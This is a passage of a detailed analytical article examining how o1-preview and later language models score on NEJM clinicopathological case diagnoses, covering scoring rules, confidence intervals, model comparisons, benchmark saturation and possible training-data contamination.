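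Listing the right diagnosis has limited value, because in the same experiment AMIE helped doctors think of the right disease much more than it helped them choose it. Doctors who used AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first in 25.2% of cases, barely more than the 24.3% for doctors who used search. They had it somewhere on their lists in 51.8% of cases, less often than AMIE alone (59.1%), so they must have rejected or overlooked some of its correct suggestions. In a hospital, further tests might settle the choice, but doctors can't order any for a written case.

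The value of a suggestion also depends on how many others come with it. Checking seven diseases may be practical for a patient who has been ill for months without an answer, as is roughly true of most CPC patients, but it makes less sense for someone with an ordinary cough. The Bond score is a reasonably good measure of a second opinion on a difficult case, but a poor one of a doctor's whole job.

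### The study with the opposite headline

A study published on 13 April 2026, less than three weeks before the *Science* article, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models, including o1, and found that differential diagnosis was their weakest skill. HealthDay (2026) reported that all the models failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions but fewer than 40% of the final-diagnosis questions.

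The cases were 29 teaching exercises from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each reveals a patient's story in steps and asks questions along the way, including which diagnoses to consider, which tests to order and what the final diagnosis is. The questions are multiple choice and can have several right answers. The models replied in their own words, and a medical student matched each reply to the options in the manual's answer key.

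Rao and colleagues gave an answer full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one, and counted anything less as a failure. This is almost the reverse of the Bond score, under which one right entry is enough and wrong entries are not penalized. o1-preview's anthrax list scored 5, but it would have failed under the stricter rule if even one of its seven entries, such as tick-borne relapsing fever, was wrong according to the answer key.

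An all-or-nothing scoring rule produces high failure rates even when most of an answer is right. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all eight right only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the time, so it will fail about 83% of the time.

The study's other results suggest that something like this happened. Rao and colleagues also calculated an overall score, called PrIME-LLM, from each model's accuracy in five areas. They plotted the five accuracies on a five-sided chart and measured the area inside, as a share of the area for a perfect model:

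PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.78. If its accuracy on differential diagnosis had been 0.2, perfect results in the other four areas would have brought its score to only (3 + 2 × 0.2) / 5, or 0.68. To reach 0.78, it needed an accuracy of at least 0.45. The accuracy figures must therefore include credit for partly correct answers, which the failure rates leave out.

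Differential diagnosis was still the weakest area by this more forgiving measure, though the weakness was much less dramatic than a failure rate above 80%. Across the models, accuracy on differentials was about 8 percentage points lower than on questions about tests and 21 points lower than on the final diagnosis.

Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, makes the contrast look sharper than it was. It pairs the 80% failure rate with the statement that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Under the same scoring rule, that statement would be inconsistent with a failure rate of up to 40% on the final diagnosis, so the release probably compares a strict measure of one skill with a lenient measure of the other.

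The scoring rule probably explains most of the conflict between the two headlines, but the tasks also differed. A CPC has one true diagnosis and gives the model a nearly complete case, whereas Rao and colleagues asked for a full set of reasonable diagnoses near the start, when the models had less information. Rao's team also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the performance of some of the newer models.

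Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" instead of keeping several possibilities open. That may be true, but the failure rate cannot establish it, because a model also failed a question if it listed one disease too many.

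## How often was o1-preview right?

o1-preview's first diagnosis was correct in about half of the cases, and the correct diagnosis was somewhere on its list in nearly four out of five. Brodeur and colleagues also report two higher figures, which give credit for answers that were only close:

| What counts as a success | Successes | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 75 of 143 | 52% | 44–61% |
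| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list (Bond score 5) | 112 of 143 | 78.3% | 70.7–84.8% |
| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list (Bond score 4 or 5) | 62 of 70 | 88.6% | limits not stated; about 79–95% |
| At least a potentially helpful diagnosis on the list (Bond score 3, 4 or 5) | 140 of 143 | 97.9% | 94.0–99.6% |

The article gives percentages, and the counts are calculated from them. Both 74 and 75 cases out of 143 round to 52%, but only 75 produces the published interval. The article shows the interval for the 88.6% on a chart without giving its limits as numbers, so the range in the table was calculated by the same method.

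A 95% confidence interval is a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, given the number of cases. The interval for o1-preview's first answer runs from 44% to 61%, so it is unclear whether that answer would be right more often than wrong on a new batch of similar cases. The intervals don't account for mistakes in marking, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

In the full set of 143 cases, o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first on its list in 75 and lower down in another 37. In 28 cases the list contained only something close or related, and in the last three it contained nothing likely to help.

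### What each figure is good for

The 52% is the relevant figure for a doctor deciding how far to trust the model's first answer. The 78.3% is more relevant to a second opinion, because it is the share of cases in which the model's full list included the right disease, though the doctor would still have to recognize it among the other suggestions.

The 97.9% figure supports the much weaker claim that the lists were rarely useless. It doesn't mean o1-preview was 98% accurate, since a list that names several wrong bacteria and omits the right one can score 3. Brodeur and colleagues encourage that misreading a little when they write that the model "was accurate on 97.9%" of cases under the looser standard.

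On the 70 cases used to compare the two models, o1-preview's list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 62 (88.6%), while GPT-4 scored 72.9%. On the full set of 143 cases, o1-preview's list included the exact diagnosis in 78.3%. If that rate also held for the 70 cases, about 55 of the 62 successful lists included the exact diagnosis and seven included only a very close one.

The gap between 78.3% and 88.6% could come from the looser standard, the different set of cases, or both, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the share of very close answers.

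In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that o1-preview could produce "a high quality differential in almost 90 percent of cases." This fairly summarizes the 88.6% if "high quality" means a Bond score of 4 or 5. But the figure comes from only about half of the cases, which is not clear from the sentence, and a reader could easily take "high quality" to mean correct. The sentence is not in the journal article.

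### Which figures the press chose

Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) correctly describes the 78% figure as the rate at which o1-preview's list included the right diagnosis, and compares it with a success rate of about 30% for physicians. The *Science* article compares o1-preview with physicians on only 101 of the cases, so the two percentages probably come from different sets of cases.

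The medical reference service epocrates gave a fuller account in *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), which reports the 78.3% and 52% figures together and adds that accuracy rose to 97.9% when "near-miss" diagnoses were included. This is accurate, although some of the diagnoses counted as near misses were not very close to the correct one.

The non-profit site Lifespan.io used the same three figures but mislabeled the last. According to *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*, accuracy reached 97.9% when "very close" answers also counted. Counting those answers gives 88.6%, and the 97.9% also includes answers that were merely related and might have helped. A reader would wrongly conclude that o1-preview was exactly or almost exactly right in all but three cases.

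None of these articles mentions the 88.6%. Some general news stories concentrated on the emergency room and gave no score for the published cases. They include the NPR story *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) and Fortune's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026).

Thomas Buckley, one of the study's two lead authors, thinks the results suggest that o1-preview's diagnoses on these cases were nearly optimal, according to Harvard Magazine. That is hard to reconcile with o1-preview's first answer being wrong almost half the time, unless the best possible score is well below 100%.

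A perfect score may be impossible, because the model probably never received the decisive test result and some diseases can't be told apart without one. In the cases used to test Internist-1, even the invited experts got 35 of 43 diagnoses right. The study does not estimate the best achievable score on its own cases, so it doesn't show how close o1-preview came to it.

### The cases it missed

o1-preview omitted the exact diagnosis from 31 of its 143 lists, or about one in five. Of these failures, 28 were partial, scoring 3 or 4, and the other three scored 2 or 0.

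In the subset of 70 cases, eight lists scored 3 or lower. Only three lists in the entire test scored below 3, so at least five of the eight must have scored exactly 3.

This also limits how high the exact-or-very-close rate, which was 88.6% above, could have been on the full set of 143 cases. If at least five of the 28 partial answers scored 3, at most 23 scored 4, so the rate for the full set was between 78% and 94%.

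The main text of the article does not describe the three worst lists or the kinds of disease o1-preview tended to miss. The preprint's three diagnostic examples all scored 5, so they don't show what it missed either. Doctors therefore can't learn from the study which patients call for extra caution.

They may not be able to recognize a wrong answer from the model's wording either. All three published answers open with a "most likely diagnosis," including the one in which the model wrongly put anthrax first. At least as published, that answer is worded no more tentatively than the other two.

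### Choosing the next test

Kanjee and Rodman also marked the tests that o1-preview proposed to order next. Of the 136 plans they scored, 119 (87.5%) received the full 2 points, 15 (11%) received 1, and two (1.5%) received 0.

Brodeur and colleagues write that o1-preview "selected the correct test to order" in 87.5% of cases. The model was asked for tests in the plural, not for one test as that wording suggests, and its published answers are long plans. A plan received 2 points if it was appropriate and nearly identical to the hospital's, though in practice it could include many extra tests and still receive 2 points. The 87.5% is good evidence that o1-preview usually thought of the tests that mattered, but much weaker evidence that it could tell which of its tests mattered most.

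A plan could also match the hospital's even when the right disease was missing from the list. There were 119 plans with full marks, but only 112 lists included the exact diagnosis, so this happened in at least seven cases. One test can often detect several diseases, and a biopsy of a suspicious lump may reveal something nobody had proposed.

The preprint gives one example of each score. They show what the marks meant, though not how good a typical plan was.

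**Case 18-2022 (2 points).** The patient had low blood phosphate and several broken bones. The hospital's doctors first checked whether the kidneys were losing phosphate. They were excreting 11.6% of it, but should excrete less than 5% when the body is short of phosphate. The doctors then measured FGF23, a hormone that makes the kidneys discard phosphate, and found it was high. Finally, they looked for the source of the hormone using a PET-CT scan with a tracer that binds to certain tumors. The strongest signal came from the top of the left thighbone.

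o1-preview asked for the same kidney calculation, the same hormone and the same type of scan. It also explained the order, which was to confirm the high hormone level and then find where it came from. The disease it had in mind was tumor-induced osteomalacia, in which a hormone-producing tumor causes the bones to soften. This is an impressive answer, because each test follows from the result of the one before. The plan also included about ten other tests, among them antibodies for celiac disease, a genetic panel and a possible bone biopsy.

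**Case 3-2022 (1 point).** This patient had Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the digestive tract. The hospital's first diagnostic test was CT enterography, a scan of the small intestine taken after the patient swallows a contrast fluid. It showed a thickened wall along at least 20 centimeters of the bowel. o1-preview proposed the MRI version of that scan, an ordinary CT scan of the abdomen, and a colonoscopy with biopsies. It named Crohn's disease as the most likely diagnosis.

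According to the published case, doctors who suspect Crohn's disease can use either CT or MR enterography, but should start with CT, partly because it is faster. o1-preview's plan would very probably have found the disease. Its 1 point reflects a difference in method more than an error, so at least one of the 15 "helpful" plans was better than its mark suggests. This is also the plan with more than 30 tests.

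**Case 30-2023 (0 points).** The decisive test was a blood ammonia level. The first result was 90 micromoles per liter, almost twice the upper limit of normal, and the level later reached 107. The patient had encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function that excess ammonia can cause. o1-preview's 20 tests included a brain MRI, a repeat recording of the brain's electrical activity and a screen for heavy metals, but not an ammonia level.

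The first test on o1-preview's plan was a stool test for protein loss, and the next two also suit a patient whose intestine is leaking protein. The model probably based its plan on that explanation. If so, the mistake began with the list of diagnoses, and requesting more tests did not correct it.

#### Why 87% agreement gave a κ of 0.26

Brodeur and colleagues attribute the low κ for the test plans to "severe class imbalance," meaning that nearly all the plans got the same mark.

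If two raters each gave the top mark to nine plans in ten at random, they would agree on about 107 of the 130 plans. Kanjee and Rodman agreed on 113, six more out of a possible 23, which gives a κ of about 0.26. The published κ is probably weighted, so this calculation is only approximate.

The imbalance explains the low κ, but the raters were still much better at agreeing that a plan was good than at agreeing on which plans fell short. On the same rough assumption, both gave the top mark to about 108 plans and a lower mark to about five, and they disagreed on the other 17.

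The split between "correct" and "helpful" is somewhat uncertain because it depended partly on how the two men settled their disagreements. The overall result would hold even if every disputed plan had lost the top mark, since about 83% of plans would still have received it.

The agreement figures cover six fewer plans than the scores do, and the main text gives no reason for the difference. In the preprint, there was agreement on 113 of 132 plans, with a κ of 0.28, so the figures changed little between versions.

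### Did o1-preview lose marks for unnecessary tests?

The marking scheme did not deduct points for a test's price, discomfort or risk. The costs mentioned in the article's supplementary tables are those of running the model.

Peter Brodeur, the study's other lead author, acknowledged the problem in Harvard Medical School's press release, which Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reprints. He warned that a model could find the right diagnosis and still "suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm." Angelo restated this as a claim that AI tends to suggest such tests. The study cannot support that claim, because nobody counted how many of the tests o1-preview suggested were unnecessary.

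The published plans give reason for concern. Two of the three include a bone marrow biopsy, which involves pushing a needle into a bone. Blood tests are safer, but they can still produce false alarms. Laboratories commonly set the normal range so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If a healthy person had 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Each false alarm can lead to further tests, some riskier than the first.

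o1-preview did not recommend doing everything at once. It suggested the bone marrow biopsy in the Crohn's case only if other findings pointed to leukemia, and it sorted many of the tests in the ammonia case into first, second and third line. The prompt also contained no instruction to keep the plan short or cheap. With such an instruction, o1-preview might have left out much of the excess, but it might also have dropped some of the tests that earned it full marks.

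The first limitation Brodeur and colleagues listed in the preprint was that o1-preview "tends towards verbosity," which they said might have raised its scores. The limitations in the final journal article do not include this point.

The study's experiment with six unpublished cases used a format that would have helped here. o1-preview could recommend only three next steps, so it had to choose. Researchers can also score the cost of the tests directly. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes a later simulation study in which Microsoft's system diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians and chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

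## How does the score compare with GPT-4 and with later models?

On the 70 cases that both models attempted, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 62, and GPT-4 in 51. o1-preview was very probably the better model, but 70 cases are too few to say by how much. Several later models have scored about as well or better on the series, though on different cases and with different marking.

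### What GPT-4 scored

In the 2023 study by Kanjee and colleagues, GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 27 of the 70 cases (39%), and its list included the right one in 45 (64%).

The *Science* article reports 72.9% for the same answers because it also counts the six lists that scored 4. Since o1-preview's 88.6% uses this looser measure, comparing it with the original paper's stricter 64% gives a lead of 24 percentage points instead of 16.

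Since GPT-4's average Bond score was 4.2, its other 19 lists must have averaged about 2.4. At least eight of them must have scored 3, one point short of counting as a success.

Across all 143 cases, o1-preview included the exact diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time. Both figures are about 14 percentage points above GPT-4's on the 70 cases. The comparison is rough because the case sets differ, but the gaps are close to the 16-point gap on the looser measure, which also counts near misses. This is some evidence that near misses don't account for most of o1-preview's lead.

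### The paired comparison

Because both models worked on the same 70 cases, Brodeur and colleagues could compare them case by case. They used McNemar's test, which ignores every case where both models succeeded or both failed, since those cases say nothing about which model is better. If the models were equally good, the remaining cases should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test measures how far the split is from even:

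χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of cases where only o1-preview succeeded, and c is the number where only GPT-4 did. Subtracting 1 is the continuity correction, which makes a false positive a little less likely when the numbers are small. A larger χ² gives a smaller P value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good.

The article reports P = 0.015 but not b and c. Since o1-preview had 62 successes and GPT-4 had 51, b must be 11 more than c. A split of 14 to 3 gives χ² = 10² / 17, or 5.88, and P = 0.015. The neighboring possibilities don't fit, because 13 to 2 gives 0.010 and 15 to 4 gives 0.022. The table below is a reconstruction on this basis, not published data:

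| | GPT-4 succeeded | GPT-4 failed |
|---|---|---|
| **o1-preview succeeded** | 48 | 14 |
| **o1-preview failed** | 3 | 5 |

On these numbers, the 95% confidence interval for o1-preview's lead runs from about 5 to 27 percentage points, so the data are about as consistent with a modest improvement as with a very large one.

Brodeur and colleagues also published a count that compares the full Bond scores. The two models got the same score on 48 cases, o1-preview scored higher on 17, and GPT-4 scored higher on five. This count treats a 5 and a 4 as different, although both are successes in the table above. The numbers 48 and 17 also appear in the reconstruction, but only by coincidence. There, 48 is the number of cases where both models succeeded, and 17 is the sum of 14 and 3.

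If the reconstruction is right, three of o1-preview's 17 higher scores and two of GPT-4's five did not change a failure (3 or below) into a success (4 or above). The finding does not depend on that cutoff, because the published split of 17 to 5 is itself unlikely to be luck. If each model were equally likely to score higher on each of the 22 cases, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time (P ≈ 0.017).

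Neither P value allows for uneven marking. If three of the 14 lists behind o1-preview's gains deserved a 3 instead of a 4, the split would be 11 to 3. o1-preview would still lead by eight cases, but P would rise to 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. For that to happen, the raters would have had to be generous with nearly half of o1-preview's 4s, since it probably had only about seven in the 70 cases.

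### Two cases that o1-preview gained

In case 26-2022, the woman with lesions in her lungs and liver, GPT-4 scored 0 and o1-preview scored 5. GPT-4 seems to have focused on eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Seven of its nine suggestions were eosinophil disorders or diseases "with eosinophilic infiltration," and none of the nine was Langerhans-cell histiocytosis. o1-preview put that disease first and listed two of the eosinophil disorders lower down, along with cancer, parasites and fungal infection.

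GPT-4 also scored 0 and o1-preview scored 5 on Case 37-2021, a patient with anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis. Despite the gap, GPT-4 had listed five of o1-preview's eight diagnoses, including lupus and sarcoidosis. But o1-preview added the right disease, down to the specific antibody, and the closely related anti-synthetase syndrome.

In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025) gave the same 70 cases to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and that has no built-in reasoning phase. For the first case, it also ranked Langerhans-cell histiocytosis at the top of its list, so at least that gain did not require o1-preview's long reasoning before it answers.

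Llama included the right diagnosis in 49 of the 70 cases (70%) and ranked it first in 29 (41%). GPT-4 had included it in 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.35). Llama also missed some diagnoses that GPT-4 had included. In case 4-2022, the patient had syphilis of the nervous system. GPT-4 had listed syphilis tenth of twelve diagnoses and scored 5, while Llama left it out and scored 2.

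Buckley and colleagues ran that test in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview. By then GPT-4's answers were more than a year old, and Llama, a free model, had at least matched them. o1-preview gave an estimated 55 exact diagnoses on these cases, six more than Llama and ten more than GPT-4. Part of its advance over GPT-4 therefore probably came from general progress among language models.

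### The weakness of a historical control

Brodeur and colleagues call GPT-4 a historical control, meaning that its results came from an earlier study. Reusing those results saves a lot of work, and here the models were compared on identical cases. But anything else that changed between the two studies could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

A different pair of the same three physicians scored each model's lists. Kanjee scored GPT-4's and o1-preview's with a different partner each time, and those partners, Crowe and Rodman, scored Llama's. This overlap is better than having entirely different raters, but the physicians' use of the scale could still have drifted over a year and a half.

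The raters also agreed less often about GPT-4's lists than about o1-preview's. Part of the reason may be that better lists are easier to mark, since two physicians rarely disagree about a list that plainly contains the answer. Buckley and colleagues later reported a κ of 0.39 for GPT-4's lists, instead of the original 0.57. With either value, the GPT-4 baseline is somewhat noisy and could be too high or too low.

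The change of prompt probably mattered less. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, tried three prompts on ten Case Records before their main test of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. All three produced similar lists, although one put the right diagnosis first more often. A small change of wording is therefore unlikely to explain a 16-point gap in how often the list included the right diagnosis.

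A language model can also give different answers to the same question, and the comparison uses only one list per model for each case. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues asked GPT-4 about every case four times, and its ranking of the right diagnosis scored 0.65 for consistency, where 1 is perfect. Some of the 22 cases on which GPT-4 and o1-preview differed would probably have a different result on a second attempt. This random variation should roughly cancel out across 70 cases, but it makes any single case, including the two above, weak evidence about the models.

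### Other results for GPT-4

The main test by Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues covered 75 consecutive Case Records from January 2022 to November 2023, some of which were also in the *JAMA* study by Kanjee and colleagues. GPT-4 included the right diagnosis 68% of the time. The breakdown by specialty suggests that this is an average over all 300 answers, four per case, rather than a score for the four lists combined. The lists averaged about nine diagnoses, as in the earlier study, so the 68% agrees well with that study's 64%.

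GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 22% of cases in the study by Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues, compared with 39% in the study by Kanjee and colleagues. In the Ríos-Hoyo study, the right diagnosis was among the first three in 42% of cases. Different instructions may partly explain the gap. Kanjee's team asked GPT-4 to rank diagnoses by probability, while Ríos-Hoyo's asked it to start with the diagnosis that best explained all the features and to include rare diseases if they fit. Ríos-Hoyo's team also removed text that referred to figures and tables, and its graders may have required a more specific answer.

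Whatever the cause, two tests of the same model differed by 17 points in top-1 accuracy, more than the 14 points between o1-preview's 52% and GPT-4's 39%. Comparing top-1 figures across studies is therefore risky. The paired result on the 70 cases is much better evidence that o1-preview improved on GPT-4.

The mix of cases also affects the score. GPT-4 included the right diagnosis in 83% of answers about cancer and blood diseases, but in only 53% for a group made up of infections, general internal medicine, hormone disorders and poisoning. A year with many cancers in the series could therefore raise a model's score without any change in the model. GPT-4 also did better on diseases with more published papers. Each tenfold increase in the number of articles in PubMed, the main index of medical research, was associated with about 25% higher odds that the disease was on GPT-4's list. It did no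 better on diseases that are more common in the population, and if anything missed them slightly more often.

GPT-4 was nevertheless a sensible baseline for its time. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* cites a study by Chiu and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more accurate than Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 on 102 of the hospital's case records.

### Reasoning models after o1-preview

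A chart in the *Science* article compares the accuracy of older diagnostic programs and language models on the series from 2012 to 2024. According to the preprint's methods section, the systems did not all work on the same cases, so comparisons between them need caution. The same is true of every later result, including those for models that, like o1-preview, reason at length before answering.

DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4 in the study by Chan and colleagues. On 100 cases from August 2022 to January 2025, its first diagnosis was right in 35%, not significantly below GPT-4's 39%. It included the exact diagnosis in its differential in 48% of cases, significantly below GPT-4's 64% (P = 0.036). DeepSeek-R1 also had the tables and image captions, which should have made its task easier.

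But the gap depends heavily on the measure. DeepSeek-R1 matched GPT-4's average Bond score, which required at least 19 of its other lists to score 4. Its exact-or-very-close rate was therefore at least 67%, at most about six points below GPT-4's 72.9%.

#### CPC-Bench

The most systematic comparison of later models comes from CPC-Bench, a large question set built from the NEJM series. In the first version of *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (September 2025), Buckley, Conci and colleagues gave several models the same 377 cases and asked each for ten ranked diagnoses. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases and included it among the ten in 84%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro included it in 78%, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in 69% and Llama 3.1 405B in 58%.

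GPT-4.1, another language model, marked these lists. Buckley and colleagues compared its marks with physicians' on 1,467 earlier lists, and the two agreed on 86%. That agreement is good enough to rank models ten points apart, but less convincing for small differences, particularly near the top of the scale, where the remaining failures include many borderline answers.

Llama's results show roughly how much the test conditions matter. Physicians found the right diagnosis on 70% of its lists for the 70 older cases, and the automatic marker found it on 58% of its lists for the 377 CPC-Bench cases. The model was the same, so the 12-point drop must come from the cases, the input, the prompt or the marking. If CPC-Bench is also harder for other models, o3's advantage over o1-preview is larger than the small gap between their scores of 84% and 78.3%, though the confidence intervals for those scores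 overlap.

Models have almost no room left to improve their scores for choosing the next test. o3 made an appropriate choice in 98% of cases, Claude 4 Sonnet in 94% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%. If "appropriate" includes plans that were merely helpful, the comparable figure for o1-preview is 98.5%, which is too close to o3's to show much difference between the two.

#### Results from 2026

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 61 Case Records from January 2024 to January 2026. They mainly studied how models react to a doctor's opinion, but they first had each model work alone. They asked for three to seven diagnoses and ran every case 20 times, which removes most of the effect of chance on a single answer.

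GPT-5's amount of reasoning can be adjusted, so it offers a cleaner test of what reasoning adds than any comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4. Its list included the right diagnosis 75.5% of the time with no reasoning and about 82.5% at the medium and high settings. Top-1 accuracy rose from 43.9% with minimal reasoning to 58.0% at the low setting and then leveled off. The cases were the same throughout, so most of this gain very likely came from the reasoning, which helped GPT-5 choose among diagnoses more than it helped it think of them.

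Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the right diagnosis 70.5% of the time without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 76.6% of the time at its low setting. Both figures are below o1-preview's 78.3%, although the models are about a year newer. The shorter lists may explain part of the gap, and the cases differ. The results don't show a large improvement, but they aren't enough to conclude that progress has stopped.

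The newest test, from October 2026, is broader. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had eight models write full second opinions on NEJM cases. Each model wrote separate reports in the roles of different specialists, then combined them into one and revised it. Physicians rated reports on 110 cases, and the researchers used those ratings to calibrate an automatic judge, which scored 3,040 final reports on another 190 cases. Among other things, the ratings cover whether the facts are right, the reasoning is coherent, and the proposed care is safe.

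OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came first on every component, and the choice of model affected quality more than whether the report followed a set structure. These quality ratings can't be compared with the 88.6%, which is an inclusion rate. They do suggest that old teaching cases can still reveal differences between strong models when the grading covers more than the name of the disease.

### Dr. CaBot

Buckley and colleagues also used o3 to build Dr. CaBot, a system that does the discussant's whole job. Given a new case, it retrieves two similar published cases as examples of style. It then makes up to 25 searches of a database of 1.6 million research abstracts and writes a reasoned discussion with citations. It can also turn the discussion into a slide show with narration that includes filler words such as "um" and "uh."

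On 8 October 2025 the NEJM printed one of Dr. CaBot's discussions beside that of Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a physician known for his diagnostic skill. This was the first AI-generated diagnosis in the series. According to Caruso, Dr. CaBot reasoned differently from Dhaliwal but reached a comparable diagnosis. According to an editor's note, nobody had checked the AI's discussion for correctness, and any errors remained in it.

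For a fuller comparison than one published case allows, five internal medicine physicians read pairs of discussions, one by Dr. CaBot and one by the original discussant, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials (26%). Guessing would have given about half, so they must have had mistaken ideas about how a machine writes. They also rated Dr. CaBot's discussions higher on all four qualities they scored, including the justification of each diagnosis.

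This is impressive as writing but weaker as evidence about diagnosis, because a discussion can be well argued and still wrong. The comparison also excluded cases in which the human discussant had made figures or tables, so the experts competed only in text, the format that suits a language model best.

In the later version of their paper, Buckley and colleagues report that Dr. CaBot answered 81% of CPC-Bench's text questions correctly, compared with 76% for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the text tasks was to find the source of a medical claim. Dr. CaBot, which could search for the source, got 54% of the 659 questions right and o3 alone got 27%, a difference of about 178 questions. Judging from the published margins of error, there were roughly 3,000 text questions in total, so this task alone could account for the entire five-point lead. If so, Dr. CaBot may be no better than o3 alone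 at naming the disease.

The team also tried it on referral letters for 72 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research program for people whose illnesses doctors have failed to explain. For this test they replaced o3 with the newer GPT-5.4. According to the abstract, it identified the working diagnosis in 50 cases (69%), but that figure includes cases where it got only the broad category of disease right. It named the specific disease or gene in 46 (64%) and put the right diagnosis first in 35 (49%).

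Some letters evidently mentioned the diagnosis already. In a subset of 26 cases where the letter did not, Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight (31%), working from a doctor's ordinary letter instead of a polished teaching case. That is still a remarkable result for patients this hard to diagnose, and it shows what the system adds much better than the 69% does.

### Can the cases still tell good models apart?

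Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the best possible that they no longer separate one strong model from another. The table collects the main results, which come from different cases, list lengths and markers, so small differences between rows mean little:

| Model | Cases | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis on the list | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70 | 39% | 64% | Kanjee and colleagues |
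| GPT-4 | 75, four runs each | 22% | 68% | Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70 | 41% | 70% | Buckley and colleagues |
| o1-preview | 143 | 52% | 78.3% | Brodeur and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 35% | 48% | Chan and colleagues |
| o3 | 377 | 60% | 84% | Buckley and colleagues |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 61, 20 runs each | about 58% | about 82.5% | Lopez and colleagues |

o1-preview failed on only eight of the 70 cases behind the 88.6% figure, which leaves little room for newer models to score higher. To beat it by a statistically significant margin under McNemar's test, a newer model would have to succeed on at least six of those eight cases and fail none of the other 62. Even a much better model might not do that, especially if a few of the eight are impossible to solve from the text.

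Top-1 accuracy has far more room for improvement. o1-preview's first answer was wrong in 68 of 143 cases, and no model in the table ranked the right diagnosis first in more than 60% of cases. The measure still reflects real differences, since it changed by 14 points when GPT-5 reasoned a little longer.

Thomas Buckley said in Harvard Magazine that o1-preview was nearly optimal, and the work by Lopez and colleagues offers a rough check on that. A clinician on their team read 78 recent cases and removed 17, mainly because the opening presentation did not contain enough information to reach the diagnosis. If about a fifth of the series is like that, a model that includes the right disease in 78% of cases has found nearly every diagnosis the text allows, which would support Buckley's remark.

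Other results from the same study suggest otherwise. GPT-5 should have come close to 100% after the clinician removed the unsolvable cases, but it still missed the diagnosis in more than one case in six and ranked it first in fewer than six in ten. On CPC-Bench, where nobody removed such cases, o3 reached 84%. A model can sometimes list a disease that the text suggests but cannot establish, so it can score above 80% even when a fifth of cases are unsolvable. "Nearly optimal" is a defensible description of which diagnoses o1-preview listed, but probably not of how it ranked them.

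Brodeur and colleagues write that language models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning." They mean mainly that the models now outscore the doctors and earlier systems tested on those benchmarks. Models can do this long before their scores get near the maximum, so a benchmark on which they outscore doctors may still show which models are better.

Researchers can also make the old cases harder by giving the model less information. In one task in the first version of the CPC-Bench paper, the model receives only the images and tables from a case. On this task, o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 19% of 356 cases and included it in its top ten in 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also included it in its top ten in 40% of cases but ranked it first in 13%.

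## Could the model have seen the answers in training?

o1-preview quite possibly saw the answers to at least some of the cases in training. About three-quarters of the 143 cases had been published with their diagnoses by October 2023, when the model's main training data ended. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the data may include these cases. Researchers call this contamination, and it may make a model do better on the test than it would on new patients. The study found no significant difference in performance between older and newer cases, but it had so few newer cases that it could have missed a large effect.

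### How an answer gets into a model

Developers train language models largely on text from the web. The full Case Records require a subscription, but a diagnosis can also appear in abstracts, students' notes, blog posts and later papers that cite the case.

Published studies of AI are one way the answers could have reached the training data. In June 2023, four months before o1-preview's cutoff, Kanjee and colleagues published GPT-4 results that included the true diagnoses for five cases. Two of these, the *Erysipelothrix* infection and anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis, are among the three cases that Brodeur and colleagues later presented as o1-preview's successes. The 2023 article left out the patients' histories, so it would have helped the model very little by itself. The o1-preview preprint reprints longer passages from three other cases, including the decisive tests, and developers may have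 trained newer models on those passages.

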